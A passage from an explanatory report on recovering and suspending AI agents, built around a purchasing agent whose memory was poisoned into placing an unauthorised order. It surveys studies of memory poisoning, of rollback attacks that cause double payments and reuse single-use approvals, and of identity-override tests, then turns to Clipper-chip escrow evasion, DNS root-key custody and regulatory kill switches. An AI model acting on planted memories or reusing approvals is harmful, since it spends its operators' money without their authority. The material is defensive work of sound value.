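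The researchers also tested a software version on 32 cases, and it correctly allowed 14 and refused 18. A simpler rule that checked each new version separately got 29 right but missed the duplicated allowance. A rule that required new permission after any change got only 18 right because it refused everything, including the 14 harmless cases. Since the researchers wrote both the cases and the simplified rival rules, the results show that the software follows its design, but not how often it would prevent losses in practice. In another test, they crashed the software at 16 points during a replacement, and each time exactly one version, old or new, was active afterwards.

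The proposal has no way to merge two copies' authority, and the software doesn't verify who is giving it commands. SoulAuth identifies a version by eight items, which include the agent's memory policy but not its memories, so the false memory in buyer-7 would not count as a change unless the company added the memory files to the list. Orders that went through before a revocation stay in force, and the proposal leaves any legal settlement to others.

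### What a restored copy doesn't know

Restoring an agent doesn't restore the world around it. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that removes malware from some files, scans them and records that they are clean. If a rollback brings back the infected files but keeps the scan result, the agent may release the malware as safe. The infected files and the clean result never existed together, even though neither was forged. The researchers call the missing property execution continuity, which means that whatever an agent relies on after a recovery must fit a history that could have happened without the recovery. They exploited such mismatches in three real agent systems, and in one the agent paid twice.

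Restoring an agent to an earlier state can easily cause a double payment. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had an agent make a simulated bank transfer, then restored it to a point just before the transfer. It paid again in all ten trials, compared with none of ten without a restore. Banks normally catch a repeated request by its reference number, but the restored agent generated a new number each time.

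A restored agent can also reuse single-use approvals. In the same study, one did so in both attempts when the server checked only the approval's signature. A server that kept a list of used approvals refused every attempt to reuse one. Zheng and colleagues propose a filter that would compare a restored agent's requests with a log of its earlier actions, but they haven't built it.

The bicycle maker's day-7 copy has both problems. Suppose buyer-7 had spent $30,000 of its allowance by day 7. The copy's memory would show $70,000 left, but the three later orders have reduced the balance to $30,000. A ledger like Zhu and Wang's would stop the copy from overspending, but not from ordering the same $12,000 of tyres again, because a second order fits within the limit.

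### Removing a false memory

The company could avoid the gap by keeping the day-14 copy and deleting only the false memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works in 310 cases, using 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of all runs, and in 50.3% it caused the intended harm in a later task. When the researchers asked the poisoned agents to repair their memories, only 56.1% of attempts removed or corrected the false content without losing any of the good memories the agents had to keep.

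False memories can also start as true statements. In one of the study's examples, a supplier's document gives payment details that are valid until 30 June. The agent stores the details without the date and pays the wrong account in July.

Knowing where each memory came from helps a lot in repairing an altered agent. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory records, compares seven repair methods on a store with 30 planted entries. Scores run from 0 to 1 and reward removing the planted entries, keeping the useful ones and preventing a relapse. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. Scanning the entries for suspicious content scored 0.036, because a plausible false statement looks much like a true one.

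But an agent can also hide the source by accident. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that reads a web page, saves a note in its own words and acts on the note weeks later. By then the note looks like the agent's own. The proposed defence gives every such note the low authority of its original source, however often the agent rewrites it. Under that rule, if buyer-7's false memory came from the saddle supplier's brochure, it could never count as approval from the head of purchasing.

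The day-7 copy may not be safe either, because a false memory can have delayed effects. The one the employee noticed dates from day 10, but the day-7 copy may contain an earlier one that nobody has noticed. And if the document that fooled buyer-7 is still in its inbox, the restored copy could read it and make the same mistake.

### Agents as guards of their own identity

An agent might be able to refuse unauthorised changes itself. *Identity Is More Than Recall* tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol models. The researchers gave each agent an invented identity with a mission and ranked priorities, then sent it four requests to change or restore those priorities. Two came as ordinary user messages, which the agent was supposed to ignore, and two came through the system channel, which it was supposed to obey. After each request, the agent had to choose one of four plans, which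 showed which priorities it was following.

GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, graded the answers. There were eight fully synthetic identities and eight that combined traits of historical figures.

| Model | Handling change requests: synthetic | Handling change requests: historical | Correct identity after a rollback: synthetic | Correct identity after a rollback: historical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
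| Luna | 85.2% | 67.2% | 79.0% | 78.1% |
| Terra | 61.7% | 51.6% | 69.6% | 79.5% |
| Sol | 89.1% | 73.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% |

The scores for change requests average the authorised and unauthorised ones, so you can't tell from them how often a model accepted a false update. They also depend on the grader. For the synthetic identities, Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers at 58.1% on average, while Astra graded them at 78.6%. The rollback scores measure only whether the agent returned to its old identity after an authorised restore.

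The test was also easier than a real attack because the fake update was openly presented as an ordinary user request. Even so, no model handled every request correctly. Operators should use software outside the agent to control who may change the agent's identity, and treat the agent's refusal as an extra safeguard.

### Three ways to bring back buyer-7

The bicycle maker can restore the day-7 copy under the same identity, start again with a new identity, or keep the current copy under its old name with fewer permissions.

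| | Day-7 copy, same identity | New identity | Current copy, fewer permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre and bearing orders | Stay with buyer-7, which has no memory of them | Stay with the old name until the company transfers them | Stay with buyer-7, which remembers them |
| Saddle order | Buyer-7 can't explain why it placed the order | Somebody has to settle it under the old name | Buyer-7 still believes that the company approved it |
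| What suppliers notice | Nothing, unless the company tells them | An unknown customer with no payment history | A familiar customer that can't place new orders |
| Main danger | Repeated orders and disputed invoices | An operator can escape a bad record | The false memory still affects what buyer-7 writes |

None of these choices should cancel a contract. The tyre order came before the tampering, and the bearings order had nothing to do with the false memory, so the company should honour both. The saddle order is harder because it depends on who planted the memory. If the new supplier did, the company has a good reason to refuse to pay. If somebody else did, an honest supplier may already have bought $19,000 of leather and steel because the order had a valid signature. The company chose to let an agent place orders, so it seems fairer for the company to bear that loss, though a court might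 disagree, depending on the contract and what the supplier knew.

The suppliers mainly need to know who will pay. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use "thin" identity to mean a link between an AI system's actions and a responsible human or company. That link is enough for the invoices, because the bicycle maker owes the money whichever copy placed the orders. "Thick" identity, which distinguishes lasting AI systems from one another, matters more for deciding whether the restored agent deserves buyer-7's thirty days of credit.

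A new identity gives the clearest break, but it is also the easiest option to abuse. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) argues that reputation may fail to discipline an agent if it is easy to start again under a new name. A company whose agent had cheated suppliers could claim that somebody had tampered with the agent and relaunch it under a new name. A public link from the old name to the new one would prevent this. The agent's debts should carry over to the new name, and each supplier can decide whether its credit does too.

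Cutting permissions is the best emergency measure because it takes minutes and keeps the agent's knowledge of days 8 to 14. A person also has to approve Buyer-7's messages, because even with its orders blocked, it could still email the saddle supplier to confirm the delivery.

For buyer-7, I would not choose only one of the three.

The bicycle maker could combine two of them. On day 14 it cuts the current copy's permissions, and a person contacts the three suppliers. It then restores the day-7 copy under the same identity and adds the tyre and bearing orders to its memory from the suppliers' own confirmations. It keeps the tampered copy offline as evidence.

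The restored agent should get its permissions back gradually. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that when a provider changes the system behind an agent's name, earlier evidence of quality expires and the agent has to pass new checks. The company could apply this to buyer-7 by limiting its orders to $2,000 for the first week. A new identity makes sense only if the company has lost control of the old one or can't find a copy it trusts.

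### Choosing the successor

The agent can't decide which copy should continue, because both copies would probably claim to be buyer-7. Perrier and Bennett (2026) explain in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that an agent can tell a stable story about itself while the state that drives its behaviour drifts. Its story also depends on the input others give it. In a small test reported in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, changing some labels in an agent's start-up text raised the share of self-introductions that included its proper name from one in eight to seven in eight.

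The operator is the natural choice to hold recovery authority over an agent that does the operator's business, but it has a conflict of interest. If tyre prices fell on day 13, the bicycle maker might prefer a copy that had no record of the day-8 order. Keeping the contracts in force whichever copy continues removes most of that temptation.

Within the company, the engineer who prepares the restored copy shouldn't also approve it. Zhu and Wang require approval from someone outside the control of whoever proposed the new version, and they don't treat approvers who share a controller as independent. Their software relies on a fixed list of who controls whom, so it wouldn't detect a secret arrangement. For buyer-7, the head of purchasing could approve the copy, and the outside accountant could check the evidence if a supplier disputes the date of the tampering. The tyre fund needs a stricter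 rule because its agent holds other people's money. The 20 shops could choose the copy by majority vote, with the shop that runs the server excluded from voting.

Whoever decides needs evidence that doesn't come from either copy:

- A log of every change to the agent's memory, with its time and source, on a system that the agent can't edit. This helps to date the tampering.
- A hash of each weekly copy, which the company recorded when it made the copy. This shows whether anyone has altered the day-7 copy since.
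- Records from suppliers and the bank of what buyer-7 ordered, promised and paid after day 7.
- A list of all running copies and their credentials, with test requests to confirm that the rejected copies can no longer act.
- A trial of the restored copy, without access to real accounts, in which it receives the document that caused the trouble on day 10.

The company has to set up the log and the hashes before anything goes wrong. If it has neither, it can't show that the day-7 copy is clean, and a person should rebuild buyer-7's memory from the company's own order records.

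## Keys split between appointed custodians: the Clipper chip and the internet's root key

The shops in the tyre fund might prefer to leave a recovery key for their agent with custodians who don't buy tyres. Unlike guardians, custodians usually hold keys for many people. Two well-known systems have divided a powerful key among custodians, though neither involves AI agents. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys would be split between two government bodies. Since 2010, volunteers from many countries have helped guard the key at the top of the internet's directory of names. Clipper was defunct by 1996, but the internet's system is still in use, and its operators replaced the key in October 2026.

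### How the Clipper chip worked

With the Clipper chip, the government wanted to offer the public strong encryption without losing the ability to tap phones. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes the design, in which the encryption method, Skipjack, was secret and available to the public only inside tamper-resistant hardware.

Each chip had its own unit key, set at the factory, and two escrow agents each kept half of it. According to the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, one agent was NIST and the other was an office in the Treasury Department. The key was the exclusive-or of the two halves, which has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they match. If one half began 0110 and the other began 1101, the key began 1011. Neither half by itself revealed anything about the key.

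For each call, the two phones agreed on a fresh 80-bit session key. A chip would decrypt nothing until it had received a Law Enforcement Access Field, which was 128 bits long:

- 32 bits for the sending chip's serial number
- 80 bits for the session key, encrypted with the sending chip's unit key
- 16 bits for a checksum, a short number that let the receiving chip check the field.

The sending chip encrypted all of this with a family key that every compatible chip shared. To listen to a call, the police would:

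1. get legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and record the call along with its access field
2. decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number
3. send the number to both escrow agents, certify that they had legal authority and give its end date
4. combine the two halves of the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use that to decrypt the call.

The unit key could decrypt every call its chip had encrypted, including calls outside the dates the court had approved. Under the Justice Department's procedures, the police had to stop decrypting when their authority ended, but a breach of those procedures gave defendants no grounds to have the evidence excluded.

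### A 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested the scheme on a prototype computer card that the National Security Agency had supplied. The receiving chip doesn't know the sender's unit key, so it can't tell whether the field contains the real session key. It can test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible values, so a random string of 128 bits has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A sender could try random strings on their own card until one passed, then send that in place of the real field. Each try took 38 milliseconds:

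65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes

With 60 cards working in parallel, the search would take under 45 seconds on average. The recipient's card would work normally, but police who decrypted the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. Blaze built a file-storage program that did this. The wait was too long for phone calls but tolerable for email and stored files.

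AT&T also sold a Clipper telephone. In a 1994 article archived by the digital rights group EFF, the company replied that users could get at the access field on the card but not on the telephone. NIST (1994) maintained that the technology had met its basic design objective.

The flaw was hard to repair. A longer checksum wouldn't fit in the 128-bit field unless another part shrank, and lengthening the field meant re-engineering many of the products. Blaze also considered making each check take two seconds, but this would have slowed honest users and made the search only about 50 times longer. If chips shut down after too many bad fields, an attacker could disable someone's phone by adding noise to the line.

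Blaze's attack let users keep the strong encryption and evade the escrow. He didn't break into the escrow agents' records or read anyone's messages. An escrow scheme for AI agents could have the same weakness. If a registry required the bicycle maker to deposit a recovery key for buyer-7, the company could deposit random digits instead. Nobody would notice until somebody needed the key, so custodians have to test the keys they hold.

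*Applied Cryptography* describes a different attack, in which a caller sends another person's valid access field. The police would then attribute the call to the wrong person. Even if nobody ever did this, any suspect could claim to have been impersonated this way.

### Why the government wanted escrow, and why it failed

The government's case was reasonable. Wiretaps help solve serious crimes, and strong encryption without escrow would make many of them useless. NIST pointed out that most Americans had minimal privacy on their phones, so Clipper would give them much more protection, and nobody had to use it. Splitting each key between agencies meant that one corrupt official couldn't release it.

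But Clipper was voluntary, so criminals and everyone else could choose other encryption. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. Only a small panel of outside experts could examine Skipjack. Both escrow agents also belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the keys offered little protection against an administration that wanted to misuse them. The Loopring customers whose two guardians relied on one server had a similar problem.

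Blaze's finding was embarrassing for the programme, but I doubt it was decisive. A 64-bit checksum would have stopped that attack, but it wouldn't have given anyone a reason to buy the phone.

### The argument over exceptional access

Exceptional access means a built-in way for the authorities to read encrypted data. In *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (1997), Abelson, Anderson, Blaze and colleagues distinguished what businesses need from the exceptional access governments were asking for. A company wants to recover its own stored files after an employee loses a key, and it can do so openly and at its own pace. The police want live communications, within hours, without the user's knowledge, and from every product on the market. That requires a large store of keys, staff on duty day and night, and a way to check requests from thousands of police forces,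 each of which gives attackers another way in.

Most of the same experts returned to the subject in 2015 in *Keys Under Doormats*. By then, many messaging systems deleted each key soon after use, so a thief who broke in later couldn't read old messages. Escrow would mean keeping those keys or copies of them. The experts also argued that access systems add complexity, which tends to create security flaws, and that stored keys attract the most capable attackers. A company that opened messages for one government would find it hard to refuse others.

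Law enforcement officials replied that they weren't asking for a secret back door. James Comey, then director of the FBI, wanted companies to design an open way to comply with court orders, and warned that encryption was hiding evidence of murder and child abuse. In 2017 Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, added that companies already look after powerful keys, such as those that approve software updates, and help people who forget the password to an encrypted laptop.

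Rosenstein's argument is better because it shows that institutions can guard a dangerous key for years. However, a company approves an update perhaps a few times a month, and everyone can see the update, whereas police would use their access secretly thousands of times a year, and somebody would have to verify the document behind each use.

In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had entered the networks of US phone companies and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law requires phone companies to be able to carry out these wiretaps. In November, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had taken call records, some information covered by court-ordered requests, and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. In Greece in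 2004 and 2005, intruders used the wiretap functions in Vodafone's network to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

In these cases, what the cryptographers warned about happened. The phone companies had not split control between independent custodians, so the cases don't show that a well-run split would fail. They also show that requests can be as valuable as keys, because a foreign spy service can learn from a list of wiretap targets which of its people the FBI has noticed. A registry that suspends agents would have to protect its list of pending cases for the same reason.

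### The key that signs the root zone

The domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns names such as example.com into network addresses. At its top is the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for .com, .jp and every other ending. Digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered an entry on the way. Two organisations share the work of signing:

- Verisign, a US company, has the zone-signing key, which signs the root zone itself.
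- Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has the key-signing key. It signs only the set of keys that the root zone uses.

PTI does this work under the name IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority. Software around the world has a built-in copy of the public half of the key-signing key. A thief with the private half could sign a false zone-signing key and use it to send people to fake websites.

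Staff and volunteers normally use the private key four times a year, in a ceremony at one of two guarded sites in the United States. It takes at least seven people in four roles, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS April 2025* (2025):

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers give access to the signing device and to a set of safe-deposit boxes.
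3. Three of the site's seven crypto officers open their boxes with metal keys that they have brought from home, and take out smartcards.
4. They insert the cards into the signing device one at a time. It then signs the keys that Verisign will use for the next three months.

Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes, so the security comes from the locks, the people and the records.

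The crypto officers are trusted community representatives, unpaid volunteers from the wider internet community who can get help from IANA with travel. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists all 14, from 13 countries including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka. Nobody affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign can serve. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* lets IANA dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year, and make officers retire after five years. At most one officer due to retire leaves at each regular ceremony, so that the group keeps its experience.

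### Rebuilding a lost key

Seven other volunteers, the recovery key share holders, each keep a smartcard with one piece of a key that decrypts the backups. Any five of the seven can rebuild that key if the signing devices fail. Three members of staff have to fetch the encrypted backup from a safe, so neither the share holders nor the staff can read it without the other group.

Share holders have to prove every year that they still have their card. Every five years, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they travel to a site to test or update it. These checks address the problem of untested deposits, and they also matter because holders die or lose interest. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who had held a card since 2010, died in 2021, and IANA lists a successor only from 2022. The other six holders could still have rebuilt the key in the meantime.

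If the key were completely lost, IANA would have time to respond. Verisign would have signatures for at least 33 more days, and IANA has committed to creating and publishing a new key within 48 hours. The people who run DNS servers would then have at least 30 days to install it.

### What the public can see

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) provides for automatic logs and video recordings of physical access to the secure areas. ICANN streams the ceremonies live, and IANA afterwards publishes the script, audit logs and photographs. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* also has a section for outside auditors' certificates. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) mentions that outside auditors, and sometimes guests, attend the ceremonies.

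IANA estimates that if 5% of those involved are dishonest, the chance of enough people conspiring to misuse the key is less than one in a million. As with buyer-7's guardians, this assumes that people go wrong independently. That is doubtful for the staff, who share an employer. The volunteers are much more independent of each other, but IANA selects them, writes the rules and controls the building.

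In 2008, the US government considered a stronger way to split the root key. Under *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, two or more separate organisations would each have held a piece. This would have better protected the key against pressure on ICANN, but those organisations would have had to cooperate every time it was used.

### A stuck safe and a pandemic

IANA planned a ceremony in California for 12 February 2020. The day before, staff found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. A locksmith had to drill the safe open, and the ceremony took place on 16 February. Internet users noticed nothing, because the ceremony was for keys that Verisign would not need until April.

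The delay was harmless, but drilling the safe open showed that a safe can't keep out someone who controls the building and has a few days. The deposit boxes contain the smartcards and the PIN is public, so someone who drilled into the safes and three boxes could presumably use the key. They would struggle to do it unnoticed because of the cameras, the alarms and the volunteers, who expect to find their boxes intact.

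The pandemic was a harder test because the volunteers couldn't travel. On 7 April 2020, IANA changed its policy so that a ceremony could produce signatures further ahead than usual. The extra signatures stay in IANA's custody until they are due, and both IANA's and Verisign's executives have to approve the arrangement. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the ceremony on 23 April covered three quarters instead of one, and the next didn't take place until February 2021. During the pandemic, volunteers took part remotely and somebody else had to open their boxes, so they served more as witnesses than as keyholders. It was the right decision, since the signatures would otherwise have run out. But it also shows that the operator can relax the rule about who must be in the room when it has a good enough reason.

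### The key change of October 2026

IANA had replaced the key-signing key only once before, in October 2018, a year later than planned. The second change took even longer to prepare. According to ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, the pandemic disrupted preparations in 2020 and 2021. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the signing devices were reaching the end of their supported life. It generated another in April 2024, published it in the root zone in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026.

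Three days before the switch, Potaroo's *Recent Articles* (2026) announced a list of internet providers that seemed not to have added the new key. The switch went as planned. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that it was assessing problems reported on some systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated problems, such as mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system that could no longer look up signed domains. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

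The new key took almost two and a half years to go from creation to first use. Most of that time was for other people's software to receive it. If a key were stolen, IANA would have to replace it much faster, and many more systems would probably fail.

### What separates the two

| | Clipper chip | Root key |
|---|---|---|
| What the key does | Opens one chip's calls | Signs the root zone's set of keys |
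| Number of keys in custody | One per chip, potentially millions | Normally one in use |
| Custodians | Two US government bodies | ICANN's affiliate and outside volunteers |
| Who must agree | Both bodies | Seven people in four roles |
| Who learns of each use | The police and the custodians | Anyone who wants to |
| Who benefits when it works | The police | Everyone who looks up a signed name |

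Secrecy explains much of the difference in how far people can trust the two sets of custodians. A wiretap is useless if the target knows about it, so Clipper's users could never have checked how often the escrow agents released keys. The root key's signing ceremonies can have an audience because the key's use doesn't have to be hidden from anyone.

Recovering an agent's identity is more like the root key ceremony than like Clipper. If the bicycle maker loses buyer-7's key, it wants the custodians to act and suppliers to know that the key has changed. The custodians can approve a new key in a public log without having a copy of the old one. If they kept copies of the signing key, they could secretly act as buyer-7, and so could a thief who broke in. If they also kept keys to buyer-7's mailbox, police and spies would have the same reasons to want access as they had with Clipper. An agent registry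 should refuse to store either kind of key, whatever powers the law gives a regulator to stop an agent.

### What an agent registry could copy

The division between a rarely used key and an everyday one would also work well for AI agents. An agent registry such as Clawdentity's has to sign a fresh list of revoked agents every few minutes, so its signing key must be online. Custodians could keep a second key offline and use it every three months to approve the next online key. If a thief stole the online key, the custodians could replace it without changing the suppliers' software.

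The registry could also borrow the yearly check of every custodian's piece, the gradual turnover of custodians, the published recordings and the reserve of signatures kept in case a ceremony is missed. Operators and suppliers should choose some of the custodians, because a registry whose staff chose them all would be partly choosing its own supervisors. The registry should also build a spare offline key into suppliers' software from the start, to avoid a two-year wait after a theft.

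Holding a ceremony for each agent wouldn't carry over. Suppose a registry has two million agents and 1% of their owners lose a key each year. That makes 20,000 recoveries a year, or about 55 a day. If three custodians spend 20 minutes each on every recovery, the work takes 20,000 hours a year, enough for about 12 full-time employees. A large registry could afford them, but they would be clerks who have never heard of buyer-7, rather than independent volunteers who travel to one or two ceremonies a year, and a thief with convincing paperwork would get past some of them. Clipper's design could have handled the volume, since each release only required searching two databases by serial number, but a thief who copied both databases would have had the keys to every chip.

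So custodians should protect the registry's own key and leave most recoveries to operators, their spare keys and their guardians. Domain Brief reported in September 2026 on half a dozen proposals to list AI agents in the DNS. Listing agents there could give them this protection at the top level without a new set of custodians. DNSSEC, the system of DNS signatures, would show that nobody had altered buyer-7's entry, but according to IANA's practice statement, it can't identify the legal entity behind a name.

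A few agents could justify having their own custodians. IANA expects its volunteers to reach an emergency ceremony 48 to 72 hours after they are called. That is far too slow for an agent that runs a hospital's drug supply, but the tyre fund can wait three days. Its 20 shops could give pieces of a recovery key to seven outsiders, such as accountants and retired judges, and require any five of them to approve a new key at a meeting that all the shops can watch.

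## Regulators: proposals and laws for suspending an agent

The custodians of the tyre fund's recovery key would act for the 20 shops and have no duty to anyone else. But an agent can also harm strangers. Suppose buyer-7 starts emailing fake invoices to thousands of small businesses that have never dealt with the bicycle maker. If the operator and the platform both ignore their complaints, a public authority may have to find out who can stop the agent and then make them do it.

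### IDs for AI systems

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed that AI systems carry IDs, much as aircraft carry tail numbers. The company that runs the system for its users, which they call the deployer, would issue the ID. In buyer-7's case, this would be the platform. Each ID has a unique identifier and some facts about the system, or links to them. They suggest starting with:

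- a system card, which describes the system and its test results
- a database of incidents that involved the system
- the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

Chan and colleagues attach the ID to an instance, roughly one chat session, because two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example if someone has hijacked one. Session-level IDs suit a chatbot better than buyer-7. If buyer-7 started a new session every working day, it would use about 250 IDs a year, and an authority that blocked Tuesday's ID would have to block Wednesday's too. The links between IDs would help, but a user can avoid them by pasting the text of an old session into a new one. For a long-lived agent, it would be better to attach the ID to the lasting identifier.

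They describe how an ID could help to stop a faulty agent:

1. The agent shows its ID to every service it uses.
2. It malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums and overloading websites.
3. The services block the ID and use the information in it to notify the deployer.
4. The deployer receives several reports about the same ID, investigates, and can shut the agent down and tell its user.

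A service can already cancel the API key it gave an agent, but the agent can carry on elsewhere, and its keys for different services don't show that they belong to the same agent. An ID helps find the agent's deployer but can't stop the agent, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer might ignore the reports.

A false ID can also lead to the wrong person. Someone could attach buyer-7's ID to their own agent and send the invoices from that agent. Digital signatures make this harder, but Chan and colleagues still warn against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

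The proposal would require IDs only in some settings. Governments could make banks ask for an ID before an agent moves a large sum, and phone companies could ask for one before an agent calls people. Other services could slow down agents without IDs instead of refusing them. Agents that people run on their own computers have no deployer, so they would need a simple way to get an ID, perhaps from an automatic service like the one that issues free website certificates.

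### The surveillance objection

A critic of the proposal objects that compulsory IDs for personal agents would create a surveillance system. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and what it knows, so anyone who certifies it as safe has to inspect all three. A personal assistant could know about its owner's illnesses, travel plans and love affairs. A liberal democracy might limit who sees this information, but most people don't live in one. An authoritarian government could run the ID office and collect in one place the information that many companies hold now.

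The critic would require IDs only for business and government agents, since institutions have far more power than individuals. A personal agent would show a user account, as on social media, and perhaps its model version. The authorities would need a court order to learn more.

This objection applies to a stricter scheme than Chan and colleagues' proposal, which lets deployers issue IDs without first inspecting each agent. But they share some of the critic's worries. They expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time and warn that governments could force deployers to reveal who is using an agent. If most services come to favour agents with IDs, people may also have little choice about getting an ID.

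The counter-proposal has a gap, because a swindler can run a scam from a personal agent. It seems better to base the rule on what an agent does. An agent that books its owner's doctor's appointment shouldn't need an ID, but one that phones 10,000 pensioners should, whoever owns it. The ID could name only the platform, which would keep the owner's name private unless a court ordered its release. An authority could then have the agent stopped without learning who owns it.

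### Registers and licences

In 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a national registry of large AI models with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. Hadfield has since argued for registering and identifying autonomous agents too. Company law offers a precedent, since companies have to register and give an address for legal papers.

An authority can suspend an agent by removing it from a register if unregistered agents lose something they need. For example, a law could forbid banks from making payments for agents that aren't on the register. An official who removed buyer-7 could then stop its payments within hours without using or changing its keys. But the operator could register a new agent the next day, so the register also has to record who operates each agent.

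A licence is stricter because the operator needs approval before the agent starts work. Requiring one is reasonable for an agent that runs a hospital's drug supply, but no office could properly examine two million purchasing agents. A regulator could license operators instead, as governments license a haulage firm for its whole fleet of lorries.

### What European authorities can do

The EU's AI Act provides for a stop function and separately gives authorities powers over dangerous systems. Neither involves holding an agent's keys.

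Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to let the people who oversee a system halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. Those people normally work for the organisation that uses the system, so the button gives a regulator no direct control. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring, but probably not buying bicycle parts.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU passed an amending law that postponed it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies that law as Regulation 2026/1744. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, also gives the December 2027 date.

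Article 79 sets out what national authorities can do about an AI system that may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. The authority evaluates the system.
2. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't be later than 15 working days.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
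4. If no other member state's authority and not the European Commission objects within three months, the measure stands, and authorities across the EU have to take similar steps.

A withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall can include disabling a system that customers already use. This procedure has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities have fewer breaches to base an order on because the high-risk rules have been postponed.

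These powers apply to the product and the companies behind it, but not to the agent's identity. If an authority recalled the software that runs buyer-7, the bicycle maker could move the agent's name, memory and permissions to other software, as Zhao and Zhao did with theirs, and keep sending invoices. The recall would also stop every honest agent that used the software. It is also unclear whether fake invoices endanger health, safety or fundamental rights as the Act defines this. The police and courts would more likely rely on fraud law.

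The Act also lets the Commission ask the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Doing this to stop one agent could disrupt thousands of other customers who may use the same model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendments expand the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising AI.

### China's identity standards

China has gone further in making suspension part of an agent's identity, though so far only as a recommendation. In May 2026 it published GB/Z 185-2026, a set of seven standards for connecting AI agents that more than 70 organisations helped to write. Two of the standards cover identifiers and their management, including how to suspend, restore and revoke an agent's identity, according to the Russian news report *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа* (2026).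 Anews' *China designing identity management system for AI agents* (2026) reports that state television described a unified framework for all AI agents.

A standard can describe how to suspend an agent's identity, but China would need a law or a compulsory register to give officials the right to do it. It took a step toward this on 8 May, when three government bodies issued guidelines on agents, Xinhua reported in *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a plan to "explore" platforms that would register agents and manage their digital identities. In sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply filing requirements, tests and product recalls. Oversight of everyday office agents would rely mainly on self-assessment and the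 platforms' own rules. The guidelines also reserve the final decision over an agent's actions for its user, but they don't explain how that fits with product recalls by regulators.

China's new rules on distributed digital identity, which runs on a national blockchain network, take effect on 1 March 2027. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that the rules encourage using the system to verify AI agents, and that Estonia also plans ID codes for agents. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for standards on agent identifiers but doesn't yet prescribe how agents will authenticate or prove their authority, according to Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook*.

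Under China's 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can already order a company to suspend a public service if the company refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. They can also have services from abroad blocked. Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026) describes a voluntary pact in November among 20 institutions, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, to build circuit breakers that stop agents when they behave abnormally.

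### Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises extending identity management to agents, so that organisations can track each agent's behaviour and establish who is accountable for it (quoted in Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). In a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, IMDA recommends running the kill switch on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with. The operator would control that switch.

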